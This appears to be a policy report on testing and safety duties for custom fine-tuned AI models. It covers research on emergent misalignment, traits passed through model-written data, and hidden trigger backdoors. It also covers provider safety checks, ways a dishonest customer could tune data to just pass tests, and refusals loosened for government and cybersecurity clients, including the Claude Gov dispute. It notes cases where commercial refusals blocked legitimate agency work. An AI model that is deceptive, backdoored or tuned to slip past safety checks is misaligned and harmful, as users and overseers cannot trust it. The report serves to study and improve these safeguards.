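The Python format still produced misaligned answers when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code. This is a particular problem for bespoke models, because clients normally use them in the same format as the training data. If a bank's training records all begin with the same system prompt, its staff's questions probably will too. A standard safety test without that prompt could miss bad answers that the model gives the bank's staff.

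### Repairing or avoiding the damage

Clean data can reverse the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. The same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 percent. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that correct data from almost any field worked. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. A developer should therefore test a repaired model again, including in the client's own format.

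Stopping training earlier may avoid the problem altogether. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and compared them. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 percent of the task and was not yet misaligned. However, the task was writing insecure code, so these figures are little evidence of how much useful skill a client would lose by stopping early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case where a model learned the training data equally well and stayed better aligned.

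### Differences between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight open models on 13 flawed datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

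Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from its original rate to the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, at 0.565, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored far lower, at 0.079 and 0.001.

The low scores are encouraging, but the researchers suspect that Qwen's unusual architecture limited what their adapters could change. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score but scored 0.425 for deception.

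The evidence on whether model size matters is contradictory. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and Vetter and colleagues found strong effects in models with fewer than 10 billion weights after training them on bad advice. The kind of training data may explain part of the disagreement. For now, a developer can't rule out the problem just because its model is small or because a different model passed the test.

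### Data written by another model

Some clients will supply data that a model wrote, such as practice conversations for a customer-service assistant. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that such data can pass on traits unrelated to its content. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed to students through numbers, code and written reasoning. The original experiments suggested that both models had to share the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data or architectures, though it was usually much weaker. Among their Pythia runs with a clear effect, the target animal's probability rose by a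 median of 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed. Content filters can't detect an owl preference in a list of numbers, so the developer needs to ask which model wrote the client's data and whether that model was misaligned.

### Testing outside the client's field

A client will naturally test a custom model on its own task, but these tests could miss harmful changes in the model's behaviour. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on records that contain bad financial advice. The model might then give an employee dangerous advice about chest pain, which tests on insurance questions would not reveal. If the insurer takes its test answers from the same records, it may also mark the bad financial advice as correct.

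Askin and colleagues trained each model on flawed answers for one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, which suggests that tests for the insurer's model should include requests for advice on subjects other than insurance. The effect was also stronger on prompts that left more room for a harmful answer, so a model that only sorts claims needs much less of this testing.

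The tests should also cover several kinds of behaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but scored an average of 0.18 for discrimination. Models trained on flawed mathematics answers also did well on the eight questions, but scored an average of 0.31 for deception.

Inspecting the data beforehand is not a reliable substitute for testing the fine-tuned model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict which combinations of model and dataset would increase a given kind of bad behaviour. On a balanced test where guessing would score 50 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 51. A specially built forecaster scored 70 percent and might help a developer decide which customer orders to test most thoroughly.

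The main objection to requiring these tests is that the experimental data barely resemble a normal client's records. Vetter and colleagues point out that models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. When they trained models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, the effect did not appear reliably, but it did appear when they used questions and answers that a model had written from the same pages. Wang and colleagues trained models on real human mistakes, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned.

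Real mistakes also tend to be more varied. One employee misreads a dose and another forgets an exclusion in a policy, so the errors don't suggest a single malicious character. Records with a consistent bias would be closer to the experimental data, for example sales calls that always play down risks or letters that discourage customers from making valid claims. These studies did not test real records of that kind.

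Developers therefore have little reason to assume that an ordinary client's data will make a model malicious. A basic check is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. Schreiber and Goldstein's test has 240 prompts, collects three answers to each, and uses another model to score them. More extensive tests make sense when a model wrote the training data, when the records share a harmful bias, or when the client has asked for fewer refusals.

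## Checks that providers run on commercial custom models

Large providers test the models that business customers fine-tune, and they can block a model that fails. Their public documents mostly describe self-service fine-tuning, because the terms of bespoke projects are usually private.

### Which services remain

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning tool in stages. Since July 2, 2026, it has refused new training jobs from customers that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. A tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires the general model behind it. OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so a version tuned on the last permitted day would work for little more than a week. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tool to close on November 30, although its fine-tuning guide tells customers to set up evaluations before training. OpenAI now directs customers to another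 testing program, Promptfoo.

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and sets its own timetable for fine-tuning them. It will keep GPT-4.1 open for fine-tuning until at least April 2027. In May 2026, it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but with restricted access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers custom versions of Amazon's Nova models. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, Amazon has stopped developing several Nova models but is keeping Nova Forge, the service companies use to train their own versions. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weights model that customers can tune and run on their own hardware, outside AWS's checks (Amazon, 2026).

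| Service | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI self-service fine-tuning | Recent users only; no new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI, tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Shut down on January 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft, tuning of GPT-4.1 | Open until at least April 14, 2027; tuned models usable until October 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft, reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 | Available with restricted access |
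| Amazon Nova Forge | Open to approved subscribers |
| Amazon Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas | Supported for existing customers, no longer a priority |
| Amazon Ergo | Open weights |

### Screening and testing before release

Microsoft and OpenAI both check the training data and then the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the process for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Software scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set level of severity, the job fails. After training, a program holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and measures how often the answers contain the same four kinds of content. Microsoft won't deploy a model that exceeds the permitted rate, and customers cannot change the thresholds. Customers can pause a training job and use the unfinished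 model, but Microsoft evaluates that version for safety too.

OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including threats, propaganda, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that misses any of them. It tells the customer which categories failed so that the customer can improve the data and try again, but a dishonest customer could use this information to adjust its data until the model just passes.

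Testing the finished model is the more valuable of the two checks, because harmless training examples can weaken refusals without triggering any data filter. How much damage the test catches depends on its thresholds and the number of prompts, but neither company gives those figures in its guide. Microsoft's service keeps only a record of whether the model is deployable, so if a hospital's model later gives a dangerous answer, the hospital can't look up how close the model came to failing.

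The data filters can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to modify the filters on its deployed models. Its training job still failed because the file contained violent material it needed for a classifier. The forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI blocked a customer's training file even though its public content filter had flagged none of the examples.

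A pass on a safety test may not be repeatable. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same data, settings and random seed had earlier produced a model that passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. This is one customer's complaint, but it suggests that a bespoke fine-tuning contract should name the version of the safety test as well as the required score.

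The model's maker can also impose its own rules when another company runs the fine-tuning. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests find training material that may break Anthropic's terms.

A determined attacker might still get past all these checks. The 2025 paper *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that the training data can look innocent and the tuned model can seem harmless under evaluation. It also describes dangerous abilities that appear only in response to a secret trigger. Developers that work closely with a client have some extra protection because they can ask where the data came from and why the client needs it.

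### Monitoring and responsibility after release

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort customers' requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Customers can attach an identifier to each of their users so OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

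However, these classifiers cover GPT-5 and later models, while OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only three GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI may monitor the older models in other ways, but a business should not assume that its fine-tuned model has the same protection as the newest general-purpose model.

According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, automated classifiers examine what users enter into custom Nova models and what the models answer, then look for repeated signs of abuse. No employee reviews the text, and the service does not store it. If the software finds a likely violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain its use of the model and may suspend a customer that won't cooperate. AWS may also report apparent child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house or another authority. The page describes no outside reporting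 for other kinds of harm.

This arrangement protects confidential business data, but it makes accidents hard to investigate. If a custom model gives a clerk dangerous advice, AWS may have a classifier score for the exchange but not its text, and the customer has the full record only if it chose to keep one.

The terms also leave much of the safety work to the customer. AWS's *Responsible use*, written for the first generation of Nova models, calls safety a shared responsibility. Customers who use Nova in consequential decisions must assess the risks and add suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards. AWS offers uncapped protection against intellectual-property claims over the outputs of generally available Nova models, but the document includes no similar promise about harmful advice. AWS also tells public-sector customers to have their legal teams check that the model's terms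 permit the intended use, and then to test the model on representative data.

That division makes sense for a general model, because AWS can't know every customer's plans, but it is harder to defend for a bespoke fine-tune, since the developer knows what the model is for.

### Versions that refuse less

Some businesses need answers that a general model would refuse, such as a sample phishing email that a security team could use to train staff. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced looser controls for customers with an approved business need. The controls cover four areas: safety (including weapons and drugs), sensitive content, fairness and security. Protections for children and privacy stay fixed.

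To get the looser version, a customer discusses its needs with its AWS account manager. AWS then supplies a ready-made adapter that reduces refusals in the approved areas, and it adjusts the output filters to match. The customer therefore gets a model with weaker refusals and looser filters at the same time. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* gives refusal rates for Nova 2 Lite with and without such an adapter:

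| Test prompts | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47.0% |

Scores for following instructions, mathematics and programming each fell by less than two points.

AWS also states that the adjusted model behaves identically to the original outside the approved areas, but the published results don't show whether it does. Refusals fell in all four adjustable areas, and AWS gives no figures for the fixed protections or for a model with only one area loosened. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that a model can stop refusing requests beyond those used in training, so a company that needs looser security controls should ask AWS for refusal rates in the other three areas before using the model.

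OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two ways the company loosened its models for cybersecurity work. It gave vetted defenders access to the general GPT-5.5 with more lenient classifiers, without changing the model's weights. It gave a smaller group access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to permit more security work rather than to be much more capable. OpenAI recommended that most teams start with the general model. That option is also easier to keep safe, because OpenAI can tighten a classifier without retraining the model.

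OpenAI now offers this access under the name Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals in some general models. Daybreak Red covers more general models and adds dedicated ones, GPT-5.6 Cyber and, with separate approval, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI sets these conditions:

- Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do, and OpenAI considers identity, trust and risk before it approves them. Buying other services does not guarantee access.
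- Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.
- They may not resell the access, build it into a product or let outside users near it.
- Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for approved users or projects.
- API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from internet addresses on an approved list.

Customers also accept limits on privacy. Approval does not include zero data retention, and a project that already has zero data retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. For the original GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, OpenAI also required stronger account security and monitored for misuse.

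Many vetted customers use the same cyber models, so these models are not bespoke, but OpenAI attaches far more conditions to them than to an ordinary model tuned for a single business. The conditions depend on what the model will do and who can use it, which is a sensible basis for stricter duties. A model that helps break into computers needs most of these controls even if a hundred companies share it, while a bank's one-off model for sorting insurance claims needs few. OpenAI also has a special access programme for life-science research, and Anthropic's Claude Gov models refuse less for government customers.

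### A drug company's model

Nimbus Therapeutics is using Nova Forge to build a drug-discovery assistant. According to the company's testimonial in AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, its tuned version of Nova 2 Lite outperformed general models such as Claude Sonnet 4 by 20 to 50 percent at predicting the properties of molecules. Nimbus has since started work on having the assistant propose new molecules. It trains the model for its own use with Amazon's tools and recipes, so the project falls between self-service and bespoke fine-tuning.

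OpenAI's 13 categories and Microsoft's four cover harmful content in a model's answers, such as threats or instructions for a crime. They would not measure the main new risk of a custom chemistry model. It could pass every test and still be much better than its starting model at finding toxic molecules, because the ability to predict toxicity helps chemists avoid it and could also help someone seek it out. A useful retest would compare the two models on that ability, with specialists judging the results.

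OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in their leading models. A framework that triggered new tests only after a large gain in general ability could miss a custom model that had improved sharply in a single field. A better trigger for custom models would be a marked improvement in any field where the model could help someone cause serious harm.

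Nova Forge raises another difficulty because customers can start from a model that Amazon has only pre-trained. They then train it on a mix of their own data and data that Amazon has selected, which Amazon recommends to preserve general abilities such as reasoning. A model normally learns what to refuse in post-training, so a customer that starts earlier can't simply compare its model's refusals with the starting model's. The customer needs a fixed standard, such as the refusal rates of Amazon's finished Nova model.

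According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, each customer must request access and wait for the Nova team to approve it. AWS lets Forge customers adjust their model's safety and moderation settings. Amazon's approval is an important check because the customer controls much of what happens afterwards.

### The cost of retesting

The number of prompts in a retest depends mostly on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the starting model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of test prompts, and the developer wants to know if tuning has raised that to 3 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts needed for each model:

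n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.03. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, which limits false alarms. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, meaning that the test will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

Testing 13 categories separately, as OpenAI does, takes 13 × 765 = 9,945 prompts for each tuned model. A developer with 100 clients needs about a million. It also has to test the starting model, but only once if every client's model faces the same prompts. Smaller changes are much more expensive to find:

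| Rise in harmful answers | Prompts per category | Prompts for 13 categories | Prompts for 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,315 | 30,095 | 3.0 million |
| 1% to 3% | 765 | 9,945 | 990,000 |
| 1% to 5% | 282 | 3,666 | 370,000 |
| 1% to 23% | 30 | 390 | 39,000 |

The last row roughly matches the typical damage that Cao and colleagues found after tuning on Alpaca. A few dozen prompts per category should reveal damage that large, and no provider could plausibly call such a test too expensive. The formula is only approximate for samples this small.

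Testing many categories also produces false alarms. Even if tuning changed nothing, each category would have about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to get worse. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.975¹³ ≈ 28%

A developer can rerun any category that fails, or use a stricter confidence level from the start. Dividing the permitted 5 percent error rate among the 13 categories raises the requirement to about 1,360 prompts per category, or 17,700 per model. The prompts also have to be different, because asking the same 255 questions three times gives much less information than asking 765 separate questions.

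Human expertise costs far more than computing time. If it costs two cents to generate and automatically score an answer, the 9,945-prompt test costs about $200 per model, or $20,000 for 100 clients. A hospital might also want one extra category about drug doses. If a toxicologist who charges $100 an hour needs ten minutes to write each prompt, 765 prompts would take about 128 hours and cost $12,750, before anyone checked the answers.

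The developer can spread that expense by reusing the prompts, as long as it keeps them out of the training data. The same prompts could be used to test other hospitals' models and later versions of the same model. OpenAI, for example, saves up to three usable versions from a single training job, and testing all three would triple the number of answers without requiring new prompts.

The same formula works for models that are meant to refuse less. Suppose an AWS customer loosens only the security controls and wants to check AWS's assurance by confirming that safety refusals have not fallen from 86.5 percent to 81.5 percent. The test takes about 840 prompts for each model and would cost about $34 in total at two cents an answer.

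## Claude Gov and the dispute over its use restrictions

Claude Gov is a set of custom models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security agencies. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed how the military could use them. The two lawsuits that followed revealed much that bespoke contracts normally keep private, including which safeguards Anthropic had loosened and how little it could see once the models ran on government systems.

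Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a custom fine-tuned version of Claude. Several agencies use it, so it isn't strictly a model for one named client. But they all belong to one government, and Anthropic used their feedback to build it.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic listed four improvements in its announcement. The models refuse less when working with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Only the change in refusals directly loosens a safeguard, although better cybersecurity skills could also help an attacker.

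Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal against the Pentagon, explains that commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material because of their ordinary guardrails. That makes sense for a public chatbot, since a person who uploads a secret document may well have no right to it. But intelligence analysts read such documents all day, so the same refusal would make the model nearly useless to them.

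In 2025, the commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the model to the agency's work.

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material differently, so the change is in the model's weights. That training could also weaken its other refusals, as in Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, unless classification markings set the training examples apart. A tester could check by giving Claude Gov and the standard Claude model the same dangerous requests, with and without a "secret" heading. If Claude Gov answered more of them than the standard model did, but only under the heading, a user could weaken its refusals by adding the word "secret".

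The intended users also changed. Anthropic's announcement limited access to people who work in classified environments. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. A refusal rate that suits a small group of vetted analysts may be too low for thousands of office staff, so a wider release is a good reason to repeat the tests even if the weights stay the same.

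### The claim of equal safety testing

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Its announcement doesn't name the tests or give any results, pass marks or refusal rates, so readers can't use it to check the claim.

It is also unclear what "the same" means here. If Anthropic used identical tests and pass marks, any test that included classified material would have penalised Claude Gov for doing what the agencies wanted. Anthropic must then have left such material out or decided which requests Claude Gov no longer had to refuse. Readers would learn more about the model's safety from that decision than from the statement that the testing was the same.

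The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a second round of testing, in which cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The testing is valuable because people who know the work judge the answers. However, tests on an agency's own tasks may not reveal that a model has stopped refusing other kinds of requests.

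Anthropic also received high-level government security approvals and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. These show that the government trusted the company and its cloud systems with sensitive data, but they are not evidence that the model gives safe answers.

Secrecy may justify withholding the test prompts, but it is a weaker reason to withhold summary results. AWS published refusal rates for its Nova model with and without looser controls, and Anthropic could do the same for Claude Gov on a standard public test. If the agencies feared that even those figures would help a spy, an outside evaluator with a security clearance could check them and publish only whether the claim of equal testing was accurate.

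### Three layers of restriction

The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes three kinds of restriction on Claude. The first is training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles that includes weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

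The other two layers are software that watches the model in use and a policy that customers must accept. The district court explained how they differ between the two versions:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusals and general principles | Different guardrails, with fewer refusals on classified material |
| Software that watches use | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but can't intervene; Anthropic can't see the scores |
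| Usage policy | Full list of prohibited uses | Shorter list, which Anthropic can't enforce by technical means |

By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had therefore loosened all three layers for this client.

The layers also fail in different ways. A trained refusal blocks a request immediately, even if the user has a lawful and urgent reason for it. A contract term doesn't block anything by itself, so a soldier could break it without the model reacting. Much of the later dispute was about whether Anthropic's restrictions could interrupt a military operation, which depends on which layer contains the restriction.

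### The two uses Anthropic kept barred

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The appeal ruling's example of autonomous warfare is a system that identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike by itself.

Anthropic had different reasons for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops, though a better model could eventually overcome that objection. On surveillance, it argued that existing law doesn't account for what AI can do with huge amounts of data about Americans, a legal gap that no improvement in the model would fix. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a risk that a test could measure.

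Anthropic says it has never tested Claude for either use. That is a good reason for a contract limit, because a buyer should know the limits of the supplier's evidence. The Pentagon could reply that it already evaluates every model and knows far more about weapons than Anthropic does, so it could run the missing tests itself. A contract could lift the ban for a particular weapon system once the model passed a test both sides had agreed on in advance, but no such test would settle whether mass surveillance should be legal.

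The Pentagon did not say that it wanted to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to letting a supplier decide.

### From "any lawful use" to two court rulings

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it began using Claude Gov. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of several prototype agreements with AI developers. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

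On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

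Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

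Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in the federal district court in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

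On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin contrasted the memo with two years in which the Pentagon had praised Claude while the same restrictions applied. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

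The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In that earlier decision, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

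The September ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 act in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's article appeared.

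### Whether a supplier's limits endanger missions

The government's basic argument is that a commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know it will work, and that an operation leaves no time to negotiate with a software company. According to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued in support of the government that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In an April post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems.

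A serious argument against trained refusals is that people could die if a model declines to translate an intercepted message because the message describes a bombing. But the two disputed bans were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In his memo, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to models on the Pentagon's systems. The government then relied on a different concern, that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery.

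That concern is technically plausible, since the Pentagon's tests could miss hidden misbehaviour of the kind Dubiński and colleagues found. But any supplier could deliver a model with such behaviour, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. A supplier could also sign an "any lawful use" clause and then cheat. Better acceptance tests and a full list of trained refusals would address the problem more directly than the clause.

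The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw enough evidence of risk even without any plot. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

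The legal question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains the majority's answer in detail in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires malice, so the judges considered Anthropic's conduct without regard to its motives. They also gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case involved national security.

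The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Lin reached the opposite conclusion on free speech from much the same events. The different wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive.

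Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop "nefarious actors" who deliberately subvert systems through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

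The majority is right that an honest supplier's restriction can stop a mission as surely as sabotage can. Henderson's distinction still matters, because a buyer who has read a restriction in a contract can plan around it, for example by choosing another model for targeting and keeping Claude for translation, which isn't possible with sabotage the buyer doesn't know about. The Pentagon also had milder options. Anthropic suggested acceptance criteria for the model, contract clauses for particular sensitive uses, and a ban limited to systems that might involve autonomous warfare or mass surveillance.

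The ruling complicates stricter safety duties on bespoke models, because a developer that insists on a use limit in a military contract now risks losing all the Pentagon's business, including work for its contractors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Unless the full court changes the result, developers can't be expected to keep such limits on their own. Congress would have to require the limits or place the duty on the Pentagon.

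### Knowing the purpose without seeing the use

Anthropic learned what the agencies needed while it was building Claude Gov, but once the models are running on the Pentagon's systems, it can't read prompts, operate monitoring software or shut a model down. It can't patch one either, because changing a Claude model means training a new one to replace it. Michael argued in a court declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and he mentioned its security-cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that those engineers get access only when the Pentagon grants it and work under the Pentagon's oversight.

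Some safety duties depend on what a developer knows before delivery, while others require information about the model in operation:

| Duty | Information needed | Who had it for Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before delivery | Planned tasks and users, and what training changed | Anthropic and the agencies |
| Disclosing changes and known weaknesses | Training records and test results | Anthropic |
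| Setting use limits | Planned uses, and where the test evidence ends | Anthropic and the agencies |
| Enforcing use limits | Actual use | The government |
| Monitoring | Prompts, answers and their consequences | The government |
| Reporting incidents | Failures in operation | The government |

Anthropic's lack of access therefore makes the duties of testing and disclosure more important, because the company has few ways to correct a mistake later. If a hosted commercial model starts giving dangerous answers, Anthropic can adjust the software around it, but for Claude Gov it would have to train a replacement and wait for the government to test and approve it.

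A developer's initial knowledge of how a client will use a model also goes out of date. An agency may commission a model for summarising intelligence reports and later use it to choose targets. The developer can't retest the model for a use it doesn't know about, so the contract should require the client to report major changes in use.

The client also has to do most of the monitoring, but the developer needs to learn from it. Claude Gov already records risk scores that only the government can use. The Pentagon could send Anthropic a monthly count of high scores by type of risk, along with examples of serious failures, rewritten to reveal nothing about an operation. Officials would share accidents more easily than deliberate abuse, because they have little reason to report their own misconduct to a supplier. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, would be a better recipient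 for reports of abuse.

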